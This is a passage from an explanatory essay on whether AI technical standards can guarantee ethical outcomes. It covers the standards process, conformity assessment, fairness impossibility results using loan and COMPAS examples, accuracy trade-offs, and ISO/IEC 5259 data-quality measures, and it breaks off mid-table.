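# Whether technical standards can guarantee ethical outcomes of AI systems

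## What technical standards are and what it would mean for them to guarantee ethical outcomes

A technical standard is a document that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results, for common and repeated use. Unlike a company rulebook, it requires consensus among its drafters and approval by a recognised body. This is essentially the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 2, which Roberts and Ziosi adopt in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* for their study of AI standards. Familiar standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers or the way electricians wire a building. Standards bodies now write them for AI too, on subjects such as data quality, bias, transparency and risk management. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, counted 517 entries in one public database of AI-related standards, though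 some are successive versions of the same document.

Developers, customers and regulators increasingly treat conformity with technical standards as a sign that an AI system is trustworthy. How useful this sign is depends on what the standards contain, who checks conformity, and what people expect conformity to achieve.

### Who writes standards, and how

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 countries that participate and can vote, and another 25 that observe and can comment but not vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. Outside organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO and Consumers International, have liaison status, which according to ISO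 gives them access to the committee's documents.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes the "7000 series" of standards on ethical questions such as transparency, data privacy and human well-being. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality and human oversight, to support the EU's AI Act. Standards made at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards, and they can carry a legal presumption that whoever follows them meets the law's requirements.

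According to ISO, a standard goes through six stages. The committee's participating members first vote on whether the work is needed. A simple majority must agree, and at least five members must nominate experts. A working group of experts, who act as individuals, not as national delegates, then writes a draft. The committee comments and revises until it reaches consensus. All of ISO's full national members may then vote on the draft over three months, and on the final text over another two. At both ballots, the text passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The last stage is publication. Roberts and Ziosi say the whole process takes 18, 24 or 36 months.

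These ballots show that national bodies with differing interests accept a text, which is a real achievement, but they do not show that the text works. None of the six stages, as ISO describes them, includes a trial of whether organisations that follow the draft treat people better than those that do not. Experts can still contribute evidence. BS 0, the British standard for standards, recommends that standards rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Winfield and Studley (2023) quote this passage with approval in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*.

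It also matters who the experts are. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and heard that civil society groups, small companies and Global South countries take little part in drafting them. One interviewee contrasted specialists whom large technology companies pay to work on standards for 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Others described companies placing staff on several national committees at once, which multiplies their influence where each country has one vote. This evidence is testimony, since the standards bodies publish very little about who drafts what. Some interviewees were more positive, and one called AI the most diverse standards process they had taken part in.

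### Processes, outcomes and documents that require nothing

A process standard sets out steps for an organisation to follow, such as carrying out an impact assessment, recording where the data came from, and consulting the people affected. An outcome standard sets a result or threshold that the system itself must meet, and leaves the method open. Schiff, who draws this distinction, notes that process standards prescribe procedures "without necessarily ensuring specific outcomes". ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, is a management system standard, a common type of process standard.

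Neither design is plainly better. An auditor can verify a procedure fairly easily, but an organisation can follow it superficially. A threshold is harder to meet superficially and lets engineers find their own solution, but Schiff warns that outcome standards can be hard to audit and open to gaming. Many standards combine procedures and thresholds. In AI, even documents on technical subjects such as robustness or bias often don't set a precise number.

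Some publications in the same catalogues contain no requirements. In ISO's scheme, a Technical Report provides information, such as survey data or a description of the state of the art. A Technical Specification covers work still under development, or work on which members cannot yet agree a full standard. Winfield and Studley write that an organisation can conform to a specification, a test method or a prescribed practice, while guidelines and definitions typically offer nothing to measure it against. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a widely cited document on bias in AI, is a Technical Report. A company may learn a good deal from it, but a claim to "comply" with it means little, because the report sets no requirements for the company to meet.

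### Who checks whom

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The simplest form is self-assessment, in which the organisation checks itself. In certification, an independent body issues a certificate giving written assurance that the requirements are met. ISO leaves certification to separate bodies and does not let certificate holders use its logo.

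Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body, usually the national one in the country where the certificate is issued, has confirmed that they operate according to international standards. For certifiers of management systems, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO's *How to become a certification body* strongly recommends. Accreditation bodies cooperate through Global ACI, which replaced two older associations on 1 January 2026 and oversees a single arrangement for international recognition. Its members come from 142 countries, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, a notice from UKAS, the British accreditation body. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

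Each upper level of this structure checks the competence and impartiality of the level below it. Only the certifier examines the company or the product, and it checks whether the company or product meets the standard's requirements. If the standard requires a procedure, the certificate covers that procedure. No one in the structure is responsible for finding out how the AI system affected people unless the standard requires it.

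Standards are mostly voluntary, binding a company only when a law or contract requires it to comply. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that few companies had adopted international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as a partial exception.

### What ethics frameworks ask for

In this debate, "ethical" usually refers to an ethics framework, a set of principles for AI issued by a public or professional body. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2024) sets out five principles: AI should contribute to inclusive growth and well-being; respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including privacy and fairness; be transparent and explainable; and be robust, secure and safe; and the people who build and run it should be accountable for it. The Recommendation is not legally binding. It asks governments to promote global technical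 standards for trustworthy AI, so the OECD evidently saw standards as one way to carry out the principles.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group, set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily, is broader. Its eleven policy areas range from ethical impact assessment to gender, culture and the environment, and its stated aim is to make AI systems "work for the good of humanity".

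All three frameworks contain some procedural requirements, such as traceable data or a way for people to challenge a decision. But many of their aims are outcomes, such as people not suffering unfair bias, systems not posing unreasonable risks, and inequalities shrinking. The frameworks attach no numbers to these aims, and someone has to turn them into something an engineer can build and an auditor can check.

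### From a principle to a person

In a hypothetical case, a company sells banks a tool that screens loan applicants, and a standard covers the fairness of such tools. Several steps separate the principle of fairness from the treatment of an applicant, and part of the principle's meaning can be lost at each one.

| Step | In the loan example | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Lenders should treat applicants fairly | People disagree about what "fairly" means |
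| Requirement | The provider shall test whether the tool treats women and men differently | Other groups, and other kinds of unfairness |
| Measure | Women's approval rate divided by men's | Interest rates, loan sizes, the reasons for refusal |
| Threshold | The ratio shall be at least 0.80 | The remaining gap, which someone has decided to allow |
| System | In testing, the tool reaches 0.84 | Anything that differs between the test and the bank |
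| Effect on people | Who gets a loan, on what terms, and whether they can repay it | |

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. The tool approves 420 women and 500 men, a ratio of 0.84, so it conforms to the standard. Bank staff then review the approvals by hand and turn down 60 of the women and none of the men. The ratio among actual loans is 360 to 500, or 0.72. The tool still conforms, even though the bank's lending falls below the standard's threshold.

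A process standard would cover only the earlier part of the table. If it required the provider only to measure the ratio and document the result, a provider that recorded 0.50 and filed the report would conform.

The threshold in the example copies the "four-fifths rule" from the United States, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that deploying a system that followed this rule would be illegal under UK equality law. Choosing the number is partly a moral and legal decision, even when the number appears in a technical document.

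In practice, an AI standard may not contain the lower steps. Roberts and Ziosi argue that a standard for a shipping container is detailed enough to build and test one, whereas standards for advanced AI need further technical specifications, such as the test suites of the industry consortium MLCommons. The measure and the threshold may then come from a different organisation than the requirement, with different members and procedures.

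### Three claims about conformity

Arguments about standards often slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

The strongest claim, the guarantee claim, is that if a system or organisation conforms to the standard, the outcome will be ethical. Few people defend it explicitly, but promotional language comes close. ANSI writes that meeting ISO management system standards can provide assurance that an organisation's "goals and objectives are appropriate and will be achieved". The European Commission describes harmonised standards as helping developers while "ensuring their solutions meet the highest safety standards".

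A guarantee has no exceptions, so one genuine counterexample refutes it. A counterexample is genuine only if it meets three conditions. The system must have conformed to the standard, not just held a certificate from a careless auditor. The standard must have covered the kind of harm in question, since an unfair loan is no argument against a standard for file formats. And the outcome must be wrong by a criterion that the standard's defenders would accept. In the loan case, a defender could fairly reply that the standard covered the tool and not the bank's staff. But the guarantee would then cover only the tool's behaviour in a test, not what happens to loan applicants.

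No number of successful cases can prove that technical standards guarantee ethical outcomes. The claim could be proved only by making it true by definition, with a standard that required exactly the result that counts as ethical and measured that result in real use. The dispute would then be about whether the standard had defined "ethical" correctly.

The likelihood claim, that conformity makes an ethical outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been, is weaker but probably more important for policy. A wiring standard that prevented half of all electrical fires would be well worth having, even though it would guarantee nothing about a particular house. Testing the likelihood claim requires a comparison, because a single case can neither support nor refute it. Suppose 10 of 100 certified lenders discriminate and 20 of 100 uncertified lenders do. The standard may have reduced discrimination,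 or the careful lenders may have been the ones who sought certification. If the rates were already 10 and 20 before anyone was certified, the standard has changed nothing. Researchers call this kind of prior difference a selection effect. Assigning the standard at random would remove it in expectation, and following both groups from before certification would at least expose it.

A standard might also make outcomes worse if claiming to follow it relieves pressure from customers or regulators. Schiff describes how a company can claim adherence to a weak standard while doing little about actual harms. Most of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought that international standards could play some role in making language models fairer. Their views are informed opinion in favour of the claim that standards make ethical outcomes more likely, but they are not a test of it.

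The third claim, the evidence claim, is that conformity gives customers, regulators and affected people something they can check. This can hold even where the other two claims do not. A record showing that a lender measured a ratio of 0.50 and went ahead anyway does not help that day's applicants, but a regulator or a court can use it. Supporting the claim would take evidence that competent auditors who examine the same organisation reach the same verdict, that organisations which fall short fail the audit, and that outsiders can see what the auditor saw. Vague requirements, certifiers who pass everyone, or confidential reports would count against it.

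Anyone can look up many accredited certificates in an international database to confirm that they exist and are valid, but this reveals much less than seeing the audits behind them would. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset showing which organisations use which AI standards. Their interviewees also noted that developers keep changing language models, so a certificate that covers a model rather than the company behind it may soon describe a system that is no longer in use.

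## Formal and philosophical arguments: why no single requirement can settle what is fair

The loan standard in the example above measured fairness by comparing approval rates. Other measures are also reasonable, and a bank, a refused applicant and a court may each prefer a different one. In 2016 and 2017 researchers proved that several of these measures conflict, so a tool that satisfies some of them must usually violate another. Ethicists have met a similar difficulty in asking how to turn an agreed principle into a specific requirement.

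### Counting a tool's mistakes

Suppose a tool flags the loan applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses every flagged applicant. Suppose also that we knew which applicants would have defaulted if given a loan. Each applicant then belongs in one of four boxes, which together form a confusion matrix. The table shows how many applicants fall in each box for two groups of 7,000 applicants.

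| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (flagged, would default) | 1,680 | 560 |
| False positives (flagged, would repay) | 720 | 240 |
| False negatives (not flagged, would default) | 420 | 140 |
| True negatives (not flagged, would repay) | 4,180 | 6,060 |

Many fairness metrics compare rates calculated from these four numbers.

| Rate | Meaning in the loan example | Group A | Group B |
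|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | Share of the group who would default | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of would-be defaulters whom the tool misses | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged applicants who would default | 70% | 70% |
| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | Share of flagged applicants who would repay | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of would-be repayers whom the tool flags | 14.7% | 3.8% |
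| Share flagged | Share of the whole group whom the tool flags | 34.3% | 11.4% |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both use the number of people the tool wrongly flags, but they divide it by different totals. In group A, the 720 false positives are 14.7% of the people who would repay (the false positive rate) and 30% of the people flagged (the false discovery rate). Statistical parity, another common metric, holds when the tool flags the same share of each group.

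The tool treats the groups identically by two of these measures. In both groups, 70% of its flags are correct and it catches 80% of the defaulters. Yet the bank refuses reliable applicants from group A almost four times as often as those from group B. The tool would also fail the standard in the earlier example, because it approves 65.7% of group A and 88.6% of group B, a ratio of 0.74, which is below the threshold of 0.80.

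### Why the rates cannot all match

The gap in false positive rates follows from the definitions. In a group of N people, pN would default, and the tool catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, since PPV is the share of flags that are right. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives the false positive rate:

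FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two factors are about 0.43 and 0.8 in both groups. Only the first factor differs, at 0.43 for a base rate of 0.3 and 0.11 for a base rate of 0.1, which gives false positive rates of 14.7% and 3.8%.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, and the difference in base rates explains why. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39%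 of white defendants reoffended within two years. With base rates that far apart, at least one of the error rates must differ between the groups if the PPVs are equal, wherever the company sets the cut-off for "high risk".

Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The base rates are also uncertain, because the data record only the reoffending that the authorities detected. US police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often, every rate in the analysis could be misleading.

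Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 20%, for instance, 20% really do default.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
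- Balance for the positive class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can satisfy calibration and both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who default. If a group has a default rate of p, and its repayers and defaulters have average scores of x and y, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. When p differs, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every repayer scores 0% and every defaulter 100%. Otherwise, at least one average differs between the groups. For example, if the base rates are 30% and 10% and defaulters average 60% in both groups, repayers average 17.1% in the first group and 4.4%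 in the second.

Neither exception helps much in practice. No one can realistically expect to predict perfectly who will repay a loan or commit a crime. If base rates are equal, the three conditions no longer conflict, but the method certain to meet all of them is to give everyone the same score, which would not help a bank distinguish one applicant from another.

Chouldechova gives unequal base rates as the only condition for her result, but her formula allows one more exception. A tool that never raises a false alarm has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it misses some defaulters. The conflict remains for any tool that makes some correct flags and some false ones. For Kleinberg and colleagues' result, the exception requires a tool that makes no errors of either kind, because calibration covers low scores as well as high ones.

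The results do not depend on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same conflict. They also assume that the true probability of default is already known for every type of applicant, so better estimates would not remove the conflict.

### What a standard could require

A fairness standard could require lending tools to have equal positive predictive values, false negative rates and false positive rates across groups. No realistic tool can meet all three requirements when the groups default at different rates.

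If the committee picks one metric, it takes a moral position. Equal false positive rates protect reliable applicants from a higher risk of refusal because of their group. Equal PPVs let the bank treat a flag as equally strong evidence of default in either group. Statistical parity keeps refusal rates equal even when default rates differ. In the loan example, the bank could achieve parity only by refusing more of the reliable applicants in group B or by lending to more applicants in group A who will default, which may harm those borrowers too. An engineer can calculate these effects, but the calculation does not settle which matters most. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The city of Amsterdam had to make such a choice when it built a model to screen welfare applications.

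The committee could instead require developers to test for bias and let them choose the metric. Developers might choose conscientiously, but they might also calculate several metrics and publish the most flattering, which Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes as "fairness hacking". In the loan example, the developer could truthfully report the PPV of 70% and the FNR of 20% while leaving out the false positive rates.

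*Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) applies this to the EU's plan to rely on standards for AI. According to the paper, conformity with standards is meant to guarantee agreed levels of quality and safety, but the two sides in the COMPAS dispute did not agree on which standard of fairness applied.

This is a serious problem for the claim that conformity guarantees a fair outcome, but only for people who accept more than one of the metrics. Someone who thinks fairness requires only equal PPVs can point to a tool that has them, and no theorem will prove that person wrong. The results are also no reason to prefer having no standard, since a lender that follows none faces the same conflict. Some tools are worse for one group on every measure, and a standard could exclude those without deciding between ProPublica and Northpointe.

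### The choices behind "accurate enough"

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Although accuracy looks more technical than fairness, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that specifying this level in a standard involves four choices, each partly moral: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, how to measure them, and what score is good enough.

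Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One app was advertised as 99.8% accurate. If 2 in every 1,000 users had melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate. Overall accuracy counts every error equally, so when a disease is rare, it mostly reflects how the program performs on healthy people. That program would score zero on recall, the share of melanomas that a program finds, but recall doesn't count false alarms. Precision, another name for PPV, doesn't count missed cancers.

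Balancing these metrics means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have melanoma. One program finds 19 of the cancers and wrongly flags 200 healthy patients. Another finds 15 and wrongly flags 40. The second is more accurate, at 95.5% against 79.9%, but misses four more cancers. Anyone who prefers the first program accepts 40 additional false alarms for each additional cancer found. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about how to weigh anxiety and clinic time against lives. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some people object to putting a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on the same scale. The judgment is harder to see when the metrics are combined into one score than when they are reported separately, though someone still has to set a minimum for each separate metric.

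The choice of test data also affects who is protected. A test set that reflects the patient population by sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis in combination has to be very large, so developers often match each characteristic separately. The test set may then have the right proportions of women and of Black patients but too few Black women to estimate the program's error rate for them.

A developer could set the accuracy threshold by comparing the program with the average dermatologist or with the best one. The program should presumably do better than specialists if it replaces their check-ups, but a lower score might be acceptable if it only helps general practitioners decide whom to refer. The same program could therefore be accurate enough for one clinic but not for another.

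In April 2026 the European standard on accuracy was still in draft. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predicted that it would cover how to select, measure and document metrics but leave the decisive choices to the companies that provide the systems and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies. They note that an ISO/IEC document on testing AI software already calls on developers to justify their metrics in terms of risk. However, that document contains no requirements because it is a Technical Report.

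Although the choice of how to evaluate a system is partly moral, some answers are still worse than others. Standards can rule out indefensible evaluations even if they cannot choose among the defensible ones. For example, a standard that required developers to report recall would expose the program that never finds a melanoma.

### Whether standards supply what principles lack

The difficulty with fairness metrics extends to ethical principles more generally. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of them listed similar principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this agreement was less valuable than it looked. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can reasonably understand these words in different ways, and the differences appear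 only when someone has to put the words into practice.

Mittelstadt's central argument is that a principle does not logically imply any specific requirement. Someone has to interpret the principle for a particular technology, use and place, and justify each interpretation separately. Even if everyone agrees that lending should be fair, that agreement does not justify requiring equal positive predictive values rather than equal false positive rates.

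He compared AI development with medicine, which has long relied on similar principles, and found that AI development lacked four things. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a legal duty to act in their interests, whereas AI developers answer to employers and shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, and tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes. Finally, patients can sue negligent doctors, who may lose their licences.

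Technical standards supply some of this. They most directly address the lack of methods, since their main purpose is to turn principles into requirements, though that work is incomplete if a committee leaves the metric open. A committee's consensus also doesn't replace the separate justification that Mittelstadt asks for. Standards can also help with accountability, because an auditor can check whether a developer documented a dataset but not whether it kept a commitment to human dignity. Mittelstadt recommended clear requirements for documentation and independent ethical auditing. Committees also revise their standards, which could in time give AI developers something like medicine's accumulated norms.

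Standards do much less to resolve conflicting aims. A lender that fully follows a standard still profits from some decisions that hurt applicants, and the standard does not require it to be loyal to them as a doctor must be to patients.

The evidence on codes of conduct is more encouraging for standards than the title of Mittelstadt's paper suggests. He cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. A standard with regular audits resembles an enforced code, but the research was on codes, not technical standards, and an audit may be superficial. Medicine is also evidence against any guarantee, because it has had all four advantages and, as Mittelstadt acknowledges, has still had serious ethical failures.

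### Following the wrong specification correctly

A system carefully built and honestly audited against a mistaken standard will reproduce the mistake. For example, an auditor can confirm that a tool's approval ratio is 0.84, above the required 0.80, without learning whether 0.80 was the right threshold.

Technical requirements also cannot settle whether a system's purpose is ethical. When the European Commission asked for standards on accuracy, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. A lender could use a tool to identify people likely to accept a loan they cannot afford, and then advertise to them. The tool could be very accurate, equally accurate for men and women, and reliable in every town where the lender operates, but each technical improvement would make it more harmful. Mittelstadt complained that AI ethics initiatives tend to treat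 ethical problems as design flaws, and largely fail to question the legitimacy of particular applications or the business interests behind them.

A standard could require a review of the system's purpose, but reviewers would need a criterion for which purposes are acceptable, and experts have found it hard to agree on one. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) reports that the 52 members of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group worked on their guidelines for nine months without agreeing on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the EU should never allow. The published guidelines mention only "critical concerns". EU legislators later prohibited some uses, including social scoring by governments. The law therefore sets some limits on purpose, but a certificate that covers only technical performance does not show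 whether a system stays within them.

The fact that a system meets a specification is not evidence that the specification is right, although these arguments do not show that specifications are usually wrong. Finding out whether following AI standards leads to better outcomes requires experiments and field studies, because logic alone cannot answer that question.

### Accepting small differences

One reply to the impossibility results is that exact equality is unnecessary. A standard could allow each metric to differ between groups by a few percentage points.

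Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this and proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a tool comes very close to meeting all three conditions, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In most realistic cases, this rules out very small tolerances but not moderate ones, and Chouldechova's analysis suggests that moderate tolerances can help a good deal. Keeping PPVs equal in the COMPAS data while equalising false positive rates would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Allowing the PPVs to differ somewhat makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

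The tolerance the compromise needs depends on the base rates. If Black defendants in Broward County had the same error rates as white defendants, their PPV would be about 70% by the formula above, compared with 59% for white defendants. Some people might accept that 11-point gap. In the loan example, the base rates are further apart. If the tool had a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 8% in both groups, its PPV would be 81% in group A but 53% in group B, where nearly half the flags would be wrong.

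So a standard could include several metrics with tolerances, and some tool could often meet it. The committee would still have to make a moral choice about how large each gap may be, and therefore who bears the remaining errors. There may also be a legal obstacle. Chouldechova notes that a developer can reach such compromises by using different cut-offs for different groups. Two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their group, which might count as direct discrimination under EU law. Meding explains that direct discrimination does not require intent.

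### Writing standards for one sector

Another reply is that the difficulty comes from trying to cover every use of AI at once. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make this argument about robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs change. They propose general standards for shared principles and vocabulary, more detailed standards for each domain, and a repository of recommended tests that developers could help keep up to date.

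Context settles some questions. A video filter for children should exclude some harmless videos if this keeps harmful ones out. A shop using AI to detect shoplifters may tolerate some false alerts to catch most thieves, although customers stopped by guards might disagree. A standard for melanoma detection could draw on clinical evidence about late diagnosis and unnecessary biopsies, and dermatologists might agree on a minimum recall.

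Even a single sector may be too broad for one set of requirements. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of image classifiers that detect disease. The kidney cancer team tested its system against six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. The tuberculosis team trained its system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American ones, to see whether it worked for a different population. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that even similar systems need very different tests. The comparison only partly supports this, because it shows what the two teams chose to test, not everything their systems needed. A hospital might reasonably want both kinds of test for both systems.

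Narrower standards help more with disagreements about facts than with disagreements about values. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about one tool in one sector, and even a standard for criminal risk assessment would have had to take a side or leave the matter open. At the extreme, the right level of detail is the individual case, which courts decide. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether someone has violated a right depends on context and needs a court's judgment.

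### Requiring disclosure instead of an answer

Laux and colleagues accept that standards bodies are badly placed to answer what they call hard normative questions, such as which interpretation of equality to adopt or how to trade one interest against another. They expect the bodies to look for an existing consensus and to resort to generalities where there is none. Their main example is ISO 26000, on social responsibility, which ISO first intended as a standard that organisations could be certified against. An advisory group objected that ISO "does not have the authority or legitimacy to set social obligations", and ISO instead published guidance without requirements.

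Laux and colleagues propose "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would specify a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, and the people closest to the system's use would decide what results are acceptable. In the loan example, the provider would have to publish every rate in the table for each group, so it could not report the equal PPVs and leave out the unequal false positive rates.

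This proposal is a better reply to the impossibility results than the others. Any developer can report all the metrics, even though no realistic tool can equalise them all when base rates differ. The proposal also lets a bank, a court and a welfare office reach different decisions about similar tools.

Disclosure still involves some moral choices, because the committee must decide which metrics and groups to include. Six characteristics with two values each produce 64 combinations, and many will contain too few people for reliable rates. If the report leaves out a group, readers cannot see how the tool treats it. But these choices are less drastic than imposing a single definition of fairness, and critics can ask for more figures without asking the developer to rebuild the tool.

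The more serious difficulty is that publishing error rates may not give the people affected any power to change them. The local decision-maker for a lending tool may be the bank, whose interests differ from those of its applicants. A refused applicant might learn that the tool wrongly flags 14.7% of reliable people in her group and 3.8% in another, and have no way to make the bank change anything. Disclosure helps her only if a regulator, a court or a competitor understands the figures and can act on them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who also want developers to document their choices, add that outside assessors will need expertise in both the technology and the values at stake. Laux and colleagues want the decision to rest with people who have the legitimacy to make it. Who has that legitimacy is a question for law and politics, which a reporting standard cannot settle.

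## What data-quality and bias standards require

The main international standards on data for AI are the five parts of ISO/IEC 5259, *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). Two other ISO/IEC documents, TR 24027 and TS 12791, cover bias. The public previews of all these documents contain no guarantee of ethical outcomes. The 5259 series aims to provide "tools and methods to assess and improve the quality of data", and TR 24027 states that "it is not possible to guarantee universal fairness".

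ISO sells the full texts. In the ISO/IEC data-quality series, Part 2 costs 177 Swiss francs and Part 3 costs 159. The free previews include the contents page, the definitions and some early clauses. The preview of Part 2 ends before the clause that defines the measures, and the previews of the bias documents end before the clauses on fairness metrics and mitigation techniques. Loan applicants would therefore have to pay to find out exactly what a standard requires of their bank.

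### The five parts of ISO/IEC 5259

| Part | Subject | What it provides | What it leaves to the organisation or to other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview | Terms, examples and a model of the data life cycle | What the data need to be like |
| 2 | Measures | Quality characteristics, ways to measure them, guidance on reporting | Which characteristics to use, and what score is good enough |
| 3 | Management | Requirements for setting up, running and improving data quality management | Detailed processes, methods and metrics |
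| 4 | Process | Common steps for acquiring, preparing, labelling and evaluating data | The choice of services, platforms and tools |
| 5 | Governance | Responsibilities of boards and managers | Management and process requirements (Parts 3 and 4) |

Part 1 defines data quality as the data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specified context". A lender therefore sets its own requirements and then checks its data against them. If it never required good coverage of women, data with very few women could still count as high-quality. An older standard, ISO/IEC 25012, refers instead to "stated and implied needs", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024). The older wording doesn't specify whose needs, so it can more easily include those of applicants.

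The other parts give the organisation similar freedom. Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series, it selects the data-quality characteristics and measures that suit its purpose and sets its own acceptance criteria, which may be numerical or qualitative. Part 3, which most resembles a management system standard, contains requirements for managing data quality but no metrics. An auditor could confirm that a lender has a procedure for setting data requirements, but would have no basis in Part 3 for objecting to the requirements themselves.

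When a model uses data from many suppliers, it can be hard to tell whose data caused a wrong prediction. ISO/IEC's Part 5, published in February 2025, addresses this by calling for clear roles in handling data throughout the life cycle, including when data pass from one organisation to another.

### Characteristics old and new

Part 2 builds on two older standards. ISO/IEC 25012, from 2008, lists 15 characteristics of good data, and ISO/IEC 25024, from 2015, provides measures for them. The contents page of the published Part 2 lists all 15 characteristics except confidentiality, plus nine new ones.

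| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Inherent in the data | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
| Dependent on both the data and the computer system | Accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
| Dependent on the computer system | Availability, portability, recoverability |
| Added for analytics and machine learning | Auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness |

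Several of the additions describe a dataset as a whole. One is representativeness, which is roughly how closely a dataset resembles the population of interest. A bank's customer database works well if each record is correct, but a training set made up entirely of correct records can still leave out many of the people the finished tool will assess.

The additions bring the series closer to what ethics frameworks require, but the organisation still makes the important choices. Part 2 defines the target population as the one a project will draw inferences about. A sample of a bank's existing customers is representative if the bank intends its tool for them, but it may not be if the bank later uses the tool for all applicants.

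### Scoring 1,000 loan records

Most of the measures in ISO/IEC 25024 and 5259 are simple ratios, as Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, explain:

X = A/B

B is the number of elements to which a requirement applies, and A is the number that meet it. For syntactic accuracy (Acc-I-1 in ISO/IEC 25024), B is the number of data items that need to be syntactically accurate, and A is the number that are. An entry is syntactically accurate, roughly, if it has a permitted form or value, whether or not it is true.

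Suppose a bank has 1,000 records of past loans, 250 to women and 750 to men. Each record has five fields: sex, postcode, employment status, income, and whether the borrower defaulted. Sixty records lack an income and 20 others lack an employment status. Of the 980 employment entries, 30 contain misspellings such as "emplyed".

| Measure | What it counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value completeness | Filled cells in the whole table | 4,920/5,000 | 0.984 |
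| Feature completeness | Filled cells in the income column | 940/1,000 | 0.940 |
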